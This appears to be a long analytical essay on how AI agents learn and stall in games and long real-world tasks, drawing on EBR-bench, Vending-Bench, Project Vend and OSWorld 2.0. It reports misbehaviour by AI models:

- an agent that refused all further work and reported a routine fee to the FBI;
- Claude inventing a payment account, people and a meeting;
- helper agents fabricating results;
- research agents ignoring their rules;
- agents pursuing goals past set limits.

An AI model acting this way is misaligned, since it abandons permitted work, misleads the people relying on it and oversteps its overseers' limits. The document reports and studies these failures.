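Training on Pokémon would be less of a worry if practising a game made a model better at other things. In their Lmgame-Bench study, Hu et al. (a different Hu) found that some gains carry over. They trained one copy of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban with a 6×6 board, and another on a simplified Tetris with a 4×4 board and two kinds of piece. They then tested both copies on other tasks, including Blocksworld, a set of planning problems about stacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy the right product.

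| Task | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 6×6 board | 11.3 | 24.2 | 13.3 |
| Sokoban, 8×8 board | 5.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Tetris, one kind of piece | 9.0 | 17.6 | 49.5 |
| Tetris, two kinds of piece | 4.7 | 5.1 | 14.5 |
| Blocksworld, in words | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
| Blocksworld, one-dimensional layout | 17.9 | 32.7 | 21.5 |
| Blocksworld, two-dimensional layout | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
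| School maths problems | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |
| WebShop | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |

Hu et al. conclude that spatial reasoning and planning carried over, while maths and coding did not benefit. The Blocksworld results suggest a narrower explanation, that the model may mostly have learned to read and act on a grid. Training on Sokoban more than tripled the score on the two-dimensional version but did not improve it on the version described in words, which also requires planning. Grids can't explain the WebShop gain, but practice at taking several actions in a row in the required format could. Performance on database queries fell after either kind of training.

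Other work suggests that training on one game can improve play on similar games. Shi and colleagues report that their Mario player improved on related games and kept its general abilities. *G1* (2025), which trained models on a set of simple visual games, found that perception and reasoning improved each other during training. This suggests the two may be hard to improve separately, which matters for the dispute over whether Claude's stalls came from its perception or its reasoning. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) examines how playing one game supports learning that carries over to another.

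These experiments used small models and games or levels far shorter than Pokémon, so they don't show whether a large model that practised a 25-hour game would keep better notes or abandon false beliefs sooner.

### Which unfamiliar games make the cleanest test

One approach is to keep a famous game and check for recall, as Hu et al. did with Ace Attorney, a courtroom game whose full dialogue fans have posted online. Models whose output resembled the fan transcripts tended to score higher. When Hu et al. hid the names, reworded the text and required the models to reason, the link between resemblance and score disappeared, and the models' ranking instead tracked judges' ratings of their reasoning. They also asked models to put shuffled frames from the first level of Super Mario Bros. in order. A few did moderately well, but this didn't track how far they got in the game, so contamination doesn't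 always raise a score.

Games with random layouts limit recall further, because a player can know the rules without knowing the layout. In Minecraft, for example, the Gemini team may have remembered how to find a stronghold but could not have remembered where theirs was. Recent sequels such as Slay the Spire 2, and the obscure card game that Epoch AI has also used, reduce recall but don't eliminate it. A sequel, for instance, shares much of its strategy with the original.

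ARC-AGI-3 probably comes closest to eliminating recall, but it stayed difficult only briefly. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 30.2%, almost four times the next-best model's score, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Astra doubled Opus 5's score in September. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also too short to test a model's notes over several weeks.

The best design for a long run is probably Hu's proposed next experiment, FireRed with the map rearranged. The graphics, rules and battles would stay the same, so the difference in performance between the two versions would come mainly from remembered geography. That gap would overstate the value of the memory, however, because a model that confidently remembers the old map might do worse than one that remembers nothing. A third version, with new names and graphics as well, would help separate the loss of good information from the harm done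 by false information. Each version would need several runs, and the rearranged maps would have to be unpublished.

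## Whether models get better at a game as they play it

A player dropped into FireRed with its map rearranged would have to learn the new layout while playing. How well models can do this matters to both sides of the dispute about stalls. Suppose two new bookkeepers each take a week to do their first monthly accounts, which an experienced colleague finishes in a day. An employer couldn't tell from that month alone that one will halve her time every month and catch up in the fourth, while the other will repeat his mistakes and still take a week at the end of the year.

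Claude rarely had to do the same thing twice in the Pokémon runs, because a player gets past most obstacles once and moves on. The boulder puzzles that Opus 4.7 solved again from its notes are an exception. Claude improved from one release to the next, but Anthropic made those improvements between runs.

Playing doesn't change the model itself, so anything it learns during a run has to stay in its context window or its notes. The podcast host Dwarkesh, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes why some people think this could be enough. Employers often say that a new employee takes six months or more to become worth the cost, and a large enough context window might hold those six months. To test whether models can learn this way, researchers need a game that a model can play many times, with a score each time.

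### A board game that few people write about

In July 2026, Epoch AI, the group behind the SpireClimb test, published EBR-bench, in which a model plays the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. According to Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the researchers wanted a game that models would start out weak at but could in principle improve at. Earthborne Rangers is fairly obscure, so models have probably memorised little about it. It also consists almost entirely of cards and needs hardly any spatial reasoning, so poor vision, which complicates nearly every Pokémon result, can't be the main cause of a low score.

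The player explores a wilderness, deals with animals and obstacles, and completes missions. Epoch uses the first five in-game days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25 days. Those five days take an experienced person two to four hours to play. The score is the number of objectives completed out of 21, including missions, rewards and notable story events. The model can read the rulebook, look up cards and see the map, and it has a text-based route-finder in case it misreads the map.

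In the July version, each model played 10 or 30 times in a row. Epoch told it that only the last fifth of its playthroughs would count, which left 8 or 24 for practice, and encouraged it to take notes and learn from its mistakes.

The notes matter because ten playthroughs don't fit in a context window. Epoch AI's continually updated description of the benchmark, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, reports that models compact their context several times per playthrough. At Epoch's usual compaction threshold of 250,000 tokens, even two compactions per playthrough would mean about 500,000 tokens, or five million over ten playthroughs.

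### Thirty playthroughs without improvement

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about as well at the end of 30 playthroughs as at the beginning. All three stayed far below the 20 objectives that one experienced human player completed. They did reasonably well for beginners, since Epoch guessed that a new human player would complete between zero and eight objectives on a first playthrough. The newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started from a higher score.

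Much of the trouble came from a rule called fatigue. In most games, an attack reduces a player's health points. In Earthborne Rangers, it removes cards from the player's 24-card deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards a round to fatigue, and someone playing at random loses 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each lost 2.1. Epoch's figures for the length of a day fit a simple formula, which suggests that the player also uses up one card a round by drawing it:

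rounds per day = 24 / (1 + *f*),

where *f* is the fatigue per round. This gives the expert 15 rounds, the two models 7.7 and the random player 5.3. Over five days, the expert has about 75 rounds in which to pursue objectives and the models have about 39.

The lack of improvement in fatigue is stronger evidence than the flat scores that the models didn't learn from playing. A model could learn a lot about the game and still miss the same objectives, because most of them take many steps. But fatigue gives it feedback every round, and 30 playthroughs contain more than a thousand rounds. Experts neutralise the animals and obstacles that cause fatigue before they pursue an objective, while the models often went straight for the objective and didn't use cards that would have protected them.

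They also experimented very little. The choice of deck is the most important decision in a playthrough, and Epoch thinks the best deck might score twice as high as the worst. Decks can be roughly sorted into 32 kinds (four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles), but the models spent between half and all of their practice playthroughs on a single kind. Some repetition is sensible, because the result of one game with a new deck depends partly on the luck of the draw, but a model that always plays the same kind can't learn whether another is better. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter or a fifth as many decks as two older models, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1.

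Gemini 3.1 Pro wasted its last four practice playthroughs before the scored games (21 to 24) by ending each one as fast as it could.

Epoch also gave the models a strategy guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of. With it, the models completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, which the researchers considered a modest gain from something close to an answer key. A later version that recommended a specific deck and listed the steps to follow helped more. The models could evidently use good instructions better than the first guide's results suggested, so at least part of their problem was working out those instructions for themselves.

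In the July report, Epoch ran each model only one to three times and based its figures for human play on one person's recollections. It acknowledged that a better set-up might improve the models' results, though quick trials with code execution and with the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Codex made no significant difference.

### Human players and an outside audit

From 15 July to 15 August, Epoch paid 15 people to play under nearly the same conditions. They used a text interface built on the same game engine, had up to ten playthroughs and knew that their last two would count. They earned $30 an hour for at most 60 hours, plus a bonus of 25% for a score of 10 or more and 50% for 15 or more. Epoch labelled the lower threshold "better than AI", a rough indication of how the models were doing at the time. Two people dropped out early. The best of the others completed all 21 objectives.

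These 13 people came from the researchers' personal and professional networks, and some had played the game before, so they probably learned faster than a random sample of adults would. They are a reasonable comparison for whether people can learn this game in ten attempts, but a poor guide to how often people do.

Meanwhile Epoch had hired Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, to examine the test. The auditors thought it was "extremely well constructed" as a game but criticised it as a test of learning. They thought the set-up got less out of the models than it could have. The agents left contradictions in their notes and added irrelevant anecdotes, much as Claude's notes deteriorated in Pokémon. The auditors suggested making the agents reorganise their notes regularly, warning them before a compaction, and giving them far more playthroughs.

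Epoch declined the first two suggestions because it considers keeping notes in order and coping with compaction abilities worth measuring in any long task. It did try 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because they cost much more and had little effect. Epoch also conceded that the test probably doesn't show the full extent of what models could learn.

Both positions are defensible because they address different questions. A company that plans to run an agent for months can have it tidy its notes every evening, and would want to know how well the agent learns with that help. A test of whether models can manage their own memory should leave that help out.

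Epoch's own experiments show how much the set-up matters. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when its harness compacted the context at 250,000 tokens than when it did so at about 90% of the context window. The difference is nearly three objectives, about as much as the July strategy guide added. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower at the 250,000-token threshold. These results count against the idea that bigger context windows will be enough for models to learn as they play, because a longer record helped Claude Fable 5 but hurt GPT-5.5.

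### The card that Astra exploited

GPT-6 Astra's score in September was far higher than any earlier model's. According to Epoch AI's staff page for Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's designers, Astra reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. The card let it skip much of the game, including managing fatigue and planning efficient travel. Earlier models had played the same card without discovering how much it could do. The best human player had also relied on it.

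Epoch banned the card on 22 September and now removes it from the game and all the reference material. The researchers wanted to measure how well a model learns the whole game, rather than whether it can find "one weird trick". They didn't think Astra had cheated. Epoch tested several other leading models with and without the card and found no significant difference, so older scores should still be roughly comparable.

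The ban makes sense for a test of tactics, but finding a trick like this is also valuable learning. An employee who notices that one form replaces five others has learned something about the job. The perfect scores don't show how Astra found the card. It could have learned from experience, by noticing the card's power over several games, or it could have worked out that power from the card list before playing at all.

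Epoch AI reports that since Astra's release, leading models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the best. It also plots the EBR-bench scores against its general capability index, but *Included benchmarks* lists EBR-bench as one of the 59 tests in that index.

### How Epoch measures learning

A high score doesn't show that a model learned anything, since it may have been good from the start. In July, Epoch therefore introduced a learning score. A model plays ten times, and the researchers take the better of its last two results. In a separate run, the same model gets only two playthroughs and instructions to score as high as it can immediately, and they again take the better result. The learning score is the difference:

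*L* = max(*s*₉, *s*₁₀) − max(*u*₁, *u*₂),

where *s* is a score in the long run and *u* a score in the short one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model completes 8 and 11 objectives in its last two games of ten, and 5 and 6 in the short run. Its learning score is 11 − 6 = 5.

Both halves use the better of two games because subtracting an ordinary average would count luck as learning. A model that learns nothing and scores 6 or 10 with equal chance averages 8, but the better of its two games averages 9, because at least one of them is a 10 three times out of four. The method misses anything a model learns in the first game of the short run, so it probably understates learning a little.

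Epoch can't do this with people, because a person can play a game for the first time only once. Instead, it measures human learning as the difference between a person's scores in their last two and first two playthroughs. People knew that their first games wouldn't count, so they may have tried less hard to score in them, which would inflate their learning scores. The researchers read the transcripts and saw no one treating early games as throwaways. Still, the difference in method could explain part of any gap between human and model learning scores.

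At the time of the audit, the models' learning scores were close to zero or negative. A negative score means that a model did worse after eight practice games than with no practice, perhaps because it was following bad notes. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained between two and three. Epoch's description of the benchmark still gave these figures in mid-November 2026.

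The gain for Opus 5.5 comes from one of several settings that Epoch tried, and the best of several results is usually partly luck. The samples are also small, as Epoch now runs each model five times per setting. If scores had a standard deviation of three objectives across runs, the difference between the averages of two groups of five runs would have a standard error of about 1.9. Chance alone could plausibly explain a gain of two objectives, but would be unlikely to explain a gain of five.

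So the title of the July report is no longer true of the best model, and probably not of several others. Epoch's July finding that playthroughs beyond the tenth made little difference has held up better, though it rests on models older than Opus 5.5. It suggests that models do their learning early and then repeat themselves. Epoch also saw models trying the same strategies repeatedly, and built a second set-up in which a head agent can hand games to up to four helpers, hoping this would lead to more exploration.

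### Learning the rules of invented games

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) at the National University of Singapore tested whether models improve with practice at games they could not have read about. They designed 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one, a player wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, while hard work achieves nothing. A model plays each game five times, or ten times for the five hardest, and has to discover the rules from what happens. The researchers measured learning as the average score in the last two or three plays minus the average in the first two or three.

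| Player | Best score | Average score | Gain from first to last games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Best human player | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Five best human players | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

The best human player reached a higher peak score than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 beat the average peak of the top five people. Its average score over all its games was higher than even the best person's, and it improved slightly more. Li and colleagues emphasise that the best people reach higher peaks than the best model, but they chose their top players by peak score, which if anything favours people in that comparison. They also emphasise that people try more varied strategies and repeat themselves less.

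They also varied what a model carried over from one game to the next while keeping the model the same.

| What carried over between games | Gain, Kimi K3 | Gain, Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 |
| The full record of earlier games | +16.9 | +11.4 |
| Short lessons written after each game | +14.8 | +11.6 |
| Workflows drawn from successful games only | +4.8 | +0.7 |
| A coding agent's own files, with freedom to check earlier feedback during play | +17.1 | +21.3 |

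The first row shows that the gains depend on experience, since models that kept nothing didn't improve. Li and colleagues also conclude that the full record can beat a summary. It did for Kimi K3, but for Opus 5 the full record and the short lessons worked about equally well, so the finding may not apply to every model.

Their explanation for why summaries sometimes did worse is convincing, though. In a game about combining ingredients into gems, one combination failed, and a version of Opus 5 that rewrites its own instructions added a rule to avoid many others, including one that would have worked. With the full record, the model could have seen that it had tried only one combination. Claude's notes on Mt. Moon had the same fault, since they included the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

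Even a model that has learned the rules may not use them well. In a game about running a haunted inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests, then filled them in an order that left a later guest with nowhere to sleep. Agents also tended to settle for a strategy that partly worked.

Opus 5 learned much more from the invented games than models had learned from Earthborne Rangers that summer, for three reasons. The invented games are much shorter, so a good part of the record can stay in the context window. Their outcomes are deterministic, so a player can learn something definite from a bad result, which in a card game might just come from a bad draw. And in half of them the same situation comes back each time, so a model can improve by repeating the moves that worked. Li and colleagues found that agents can learn more slowly in the other half, where the characters, objects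 or layout change but the rules stay the same. Most jobs are closer to Earthborne Rangers in all these respects.

#### Other evidence of learning during play

The study of stored tactical rules that The Decoder described found a similar result in Slay the Spire 2, where games are longer. Agents that updated their memory after each run reached difficulty levels 6 to 8, while those without that memory reached only levels 2 to 4.

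Thirteen agents running on Claude Opus 4.7 also seem to have learned something without having a goal. Researchers at MIT left them on a simulated desert island for 30 hours, then gave them tasks there, such as moving objects to the highest peak. UA.News' *AI agents performed tasks better after free exploration*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that the agents generally did better than identical models that hadn't been on the island. Six of them had discovered that a block flies farther if the thrower lets go in mid-jump. The paper hasn't been peer reviewed, but it suggests that models can benefit from exploring when something prompts them to. The models in EBR-bench mostly didn't explore, though they had 8 or 24 free games to do it in.

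ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* makes a stronger claim about very long tasks. It reports that agents' average performance rises along an S-shaped curve when time is plotted on a logarithmic scale (a log-sigmoid), and that learning speed has doubled about every three months across generations of models. If so, the shift in Epoch's results between July and October is roughly what one would expect. But an agent that works longer on a task also gets more attempts at it, so its score could rise even if it learned little. This is less of a problem for Epoch's comparison of long and short runs, because the model gets two scored games in either case.

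ARC-AGI-3 measures learning more indirectly, through the number of actions a model takes in an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize treats that number as a measure of how much experience the model needs, and by this standard Astra needs less than a typical person. The games are short, so the result mainly concerns learning within a few hundred moves.

### Lumine 2 finishes Cyberpunk 2077

In December 2026, an agent called Lumine 2 finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077, a large open-world game, in 23.7 hours. It worked from the pixels on the screen and controlled the keyboard and mouse in real time. The average player takes about 27.3 hours, according to *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) reports that the agent also finished Marvel's Spider-Man 2 in about 23 hours and calls it the first agent to complete the whole main story of modern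 big-budget games.

Lumine 2 is a different kind of system from Claude, which complicates what looks like a huge advance over Claude's year in Pokémon Red. Its developers started from Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small general model, and trained it on more than 10,000 hours of gameplay from 134 games. *Lumine* (2025) describes its predecessor, which looked at the screen five times a second, sent keyboard and mouse commands at 30 a second, and reasoned in words only when necessary. As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, Claude had no such training for Pokémon Red, and it wrote out its reasoning before nearly every move. Opus 5.5 got better at Earthborne Rangers during its run, whereas Lumine 2 got good at games before its run began. Only improvement during a run would help an agent in a job for which nobody has collected 10,000 hours of examples.

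Lumine 2 finished Phantom Liberty, an expansion to Cyberpunk 2077 that it had never seen in training. Because an expansion keeps the controls, combat and look of the original, this shows that the agent's skills carry over to new missions, but it is weaker evidence that the agent can learn a new game. Lumine 2 also made progress in some games it hadn't trained on, including Honkai: Star Rail.

Lumine 2 keeps a detailed record of only the last 24 seconds and a coarser one of the last several minutes, yet it got through stories that last a day. This is probably because the game displays much of what a player would otherwise have to remember. Cyberpunk 2077 shows the current objective and marks the way to it on the map, so a player can follow the marker without remembering what happened hours earlier. Pokémon Red has no such markers, and Claude had to keep its own list of what to do next. A long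 game can therefore require very little long-term memory, and the length of a run is a poor measure of how much the player had to remember.

According to Zou, Lumine 2's recurring failures come from poor memory for what it has seen and poor in-context learning, the ability to learn from recent experience without further training. Controlling the character is no longer its main difficulty. Epoch's researchers found similar weaknesses in much larger models playing a card game. The similarity is suggestive, but Lumine 2 remembers only minutes of play, so it is bound to have trouble with anything that takes longer. Claude needed weeks to find one card key in the Silph Co. building. In the same search, Lumine 2 would have had no record of the floors it had searched an hour before.

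## Whether the same stalls appear in real long tasks

Viewers of the Pokémon streams cared about an agent getting lost in an office building mostly because of what it might mean for agents at work. Since early 2025, researchers have also given models long jobs directly, such as running a shop, filing expense claims on an office computer and carrying out a research project. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a real shop in the same spring that it got lost in Mt. Moon. Some of these jobs went wrong much as the games did, and others in ways that don't show up in a game.

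### Goods that hadn't arrived

The closest match to Mt. Moon comes from a simulated vending-machine business that some viewers compared with it at the time. Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI-agent evaluation company Andon Labs, describe the test in *Vending-Bench* (2025). The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders goods by email, sets prices and collects the cash. A second program acts as an on-site worker and stocks the machine. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines how much people buy at each price.

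Each of these jobs is easy on its own. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, usually about 25 million tokens, and ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and measured its net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
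| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but it sold nothing in at least one of its five runs.

The bad runs usually began with the same mistake. After placing an order, an agent received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had come, though they might not arrive until later in the day, and told its helper to restock the machine. The helper reported an error because the storeroom was empty. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon, but the agents looked for a more serious cause. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model concluded that the whole system had failed and announced it was closing the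 business. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the fee to the FBI as a cybercrime and refused to work for the rest of the run.

In Mt. Moon, Claude misread an ambiguous road name, and the vending agents took an expected delivery date to mean that the goods had arrived. The models then avoided the place where they would have discovered the mistake. Claude kept leaving the cave, and Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storeroom only once, before the goods came. Haiku then emailed its supplier legal threats every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The vending agents receive all their information as text, so errors in reading images can't explain their failures. These failures are good evidence that stalls like the one in Mt. Moon also occur outside Game Boy games.

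When models recovered, they did so in similar ways too. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed. More than 800 messages later, it reread a delivery email, noticed that its date was later than the failed attempt to restock, and resumed selling. Similarly, Opus 4.5 eventually picked up the card key in Silph Co. after coming across it again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs ran the real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Project Vend. It consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided what to stock and what to charge, and talked over Slack to its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It kept notes because the shop's full history wouldn't fit in its context window.

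For a while, Claude told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March 2025, it made up a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and by the next morning it was promising to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. The episode ended after Claude wrote notes about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place. According to the notes, someone had modified Claude to believe it was a person as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what caused the confusion or how Claude recovered. Claude's false notes in Pokémon kept it stuck, but this one seems to have given it a reason to return to work.

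A belief can also be true at first and then go out of date. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, gives agents 108 tasks on a desktop computer with working copies of services such as email, banking and team chat. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one task about purchase orders, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is busy with another request, and a later message changes the budget again. Agents tended to keep following what they had read first. This resembles what happened at Mt. Moon but is not the same, because the original belief was correct.

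### Forgetting, and whether memory is to blame

The vending agents saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history at each step, though they could store more in a scratchpad and two databases. Backlund and Petersson doubted that this limit caused the breakdowns. Across nine models, they found a correlation of only 0.167 between the day the 30,000 tokens filled up and the day sales stopped, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

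That figure depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and didn't fill its memory until day 111. Its average and worst results are identical to the cent, which suggests that they come from a single run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is about 0.8. Even that doesn't show that memory was the cause, because the day sales stopped and the day memory filled are both measured in simulated days. A model that does little each day fills its memory late and also gets through more days before anything goes wrong.

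In the same experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling goods for 51 days after its memory filled. GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, which fits what Google's engineers saw when Gemini's context grew long in Pokémon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary of every day in its scratchpad and never read one back, so a larger scratchpad would not have helped.

A long record can do harm by giving a model something to copy. In its worst run, o3-mini began writing that it was advancing to the next day instead of issuing the command to do so. Each time the simulation prompted it to continue, it wrote much the same sentence again, for about 1,300 messages. This closely matches the repeated moves in Pokémon and Gumaan's finding that a record of a failed action can make small models more likely to repeat it.

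Claude's discounts in the Anthropic shop are a looser match. An employee asked why the shop gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up about 99% of its customers. Claude called this an excellent point, said it would stop issuing discount codes, and was offering them again within days. This resembles Claude 3.7 Sonnet recording that a barrier was impassable and then trying it again. But no one was asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to retry the wall in Mt. Moon, while the shop's customers kept asking for discounts. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to agree.

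In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) saw agents lose track of their instructions over several days. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, running in the open-source harness OpenClaw, the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, and rented processors for experiments. They acknowledged the rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them. Both of the papers they wrote also exceeded the nine-page limit, which was grounds for the conference to reject them without review.

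Kirgis and colleagues partly blame compaction, which would make this the same problem as the clue that has to survive many rewritings in a Pokémon run. Compaction may not be the whole explanation, because they saw many of the same failures when they repeated one study with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where the model reread a file containing nearly all the instructions on every turn. They don't say whether ignored instructions were among those failures.

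Forgetting should hurt performance more as a task gets longer, and the results from *OSWorld 2.0* are consistent with that. On tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished between 20% and 24%. None of the models in that comparison finished more than 10% of the tasks that take between 137 and 163 minutes, and none finished any of the longer ones. In one example of forgetting, agents lost exact figures from an expense claim as they moved between applications. But longer tasks also contain more requirements, so the drop in completion rates doesn't measure forgetting alone.

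### Revising the details and keeping the plan

The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers graded the agents' versions as conference reviewers would, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. Both scores are rejections. Kirgis and colleagues found that each agent gave up its most ambitious idea within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that.

One agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to find a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. It tried six approaches, and each failed within 14 hours. It then argued that no such detector could exist and spent the remaining days on a paper reporting a negative result. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". Opus 4.6 had made much the same mistake in Victory Road, where it tried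 many tiles without success and began to doubt that there was a switch.

The research agent received a "weak reject" in each of ten rounds of AI review. It responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims until the paper was accurate but claimed very little. It could have started again by handing the question to a helper with a clean context, but it rarely did. Claude's circuits of Cerulean City were worse, since the research agent at least ran new experiments between rounds. In both cases, the model responded to each small failure but never to how many there had been.

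Human researchers also cling to failing projects, and the set-up may have encouraged the agents to do so. Kirgis and colleagues required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing. They ran only five attempts, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own approaches to the question. Some of the team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. These are reasons to doubt how general the result is, but both of the AI-written papers seem to have been clearly bad.

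The AI reviewers did better than the critic in Gemini's Pokémon harness. The agent's own reviewer saw only the finished paper and a review form, not the context that had led the agent astray, and it found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. But it also raised many minor ones, and the agent gave them all similar weight. No one can tell how good the reviewer's judgement was, because it never had a good paper to accept.

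A supervisor that ran on the same model as the worker helped Anthropic less. *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase of the shop, in which a copy of Claude called Seymour Cash acted as chief executive and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop more than discounts did. Some nights Cash and the worker messaged each other until morning about "eternal transcendence". Each reply prompted another like it, in a loop much like those in the games, until stricter instructions stopped it.

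Checking worked in one part of the research runs. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times. The main agent had been instructed to double-check their work, and it caught all five cases before they reached the final paper. In the Pokémon runs, false statements like these often went straight into the notes.

### Deciding that the work is done

While playing Pokémon Red, Claude wrongly decided that it had finished Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the cave. It could not make the same mistake about the whole game, because the game would still be running the next time it looked. In work tasks, the agent usually decides when to stop, so this mistake can end the job early.

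Both Opus 4.8 research runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, though the agents could check their spending at any time. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer rejected the paper again. GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake, using up its money in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. Kirgis and colleagues suspect models have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour because they learned about time from human writing.

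The agents on the office computer also stopped early. *OSWorld 2.0* allowed 500 steps per task, but the best set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 with its longest reasoning and several actions per step, used 103 on average. It completed 20.6% of tasks at about $72 each. GPT-5.5 scored about the same with a limit of 150 steps as with 500. None of the models spent more than 7% of its effort on recovering from or repairing mistakes. An agent would read the rules for an expense claim, check the bank charges, and then submit the form with one field wrong.

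The most important difference between the games and the jobs is probably what happens after a mistake. Pokémon usually blocks the player, while office software will accept a form that was filled in incorrectly. The same poor grasp of the task can therefore lead to weeks of wandering in the game and a prompt, tidy but wrong result in the job, where the failure is harder to notice because the log shows no stall.

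The full-completion score looks harsh, since one error can make the agent fail an entire task. The developers also gave partial credit, based on about 27 checkpoints per task, and Opus 4.8 scored 54.8%. If it had passed each checkpoint independently about 55% of the time, it would have completed a task less than once in ten million attempts. It actually completed one in five, so its errors must have clustered in certain tasks. Either some tasks were too hard for it, or an early mistake made it fail many later checkpoints, as a false note led to later failures in the games.

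Persistence helped Claude a lot in Pokémon but seems to help little here, because an agent that thinks it has finished has no reason to persist. Sometimes a person has to keep the agent going. Kirgis and colleagues point to a test of training small models in which someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped before the time ran out. Developers, including OpenAI in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), have also reported agents that persisted too far, pursuing a goal past the limits set for them.

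### Eyesight at the office

If Claude's vision caused the Pokémon stalls, they would probably disappear in work that comes as text, but a lot of office work doesn't. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a booking site. The agent sees the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. People close the pop-up without thinking. Of the *OSWorld 2.0* tasks that take a skilled person under half an hour, agents found 44% hard and 11% easy.

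An agent can avoid the screen by editing files and web pages directly, as GPT-5.5 did for 78% of its effort, but this brought new mistakes. In the purchase-order task, it edited the spreadsheet's underlying code and overwrote a row it was supposed to leave alone. *OSWorld 2.0* also found that agents that kept switching between clicking and coding failed most often, though weaker models may simply switch more. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) describes a later harness that gives the agent direct access to the command line as well as the mouse, so that harness's results and the launch scores come from different set-ups, as in Pokémon.

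Most of the recurring failures in these office tasks, however, had little to do with vision. Agents guessed when they should have asked the user, missed messages that arrived midway, and dropped stated requirements such as file names. Claude couldn't ask anyone for help on the Pokémon stream, so its stalls there could not show whether it would have known when to ask. In the office tasks, some agents could have asked the user but submitted incomplete applications instead.

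### How the shops have changed

By the second phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop had mostly stopped having weeks when it lost money. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, now ran it with better tools, including a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was forcing Claude to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Claude then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, which were more realistic.

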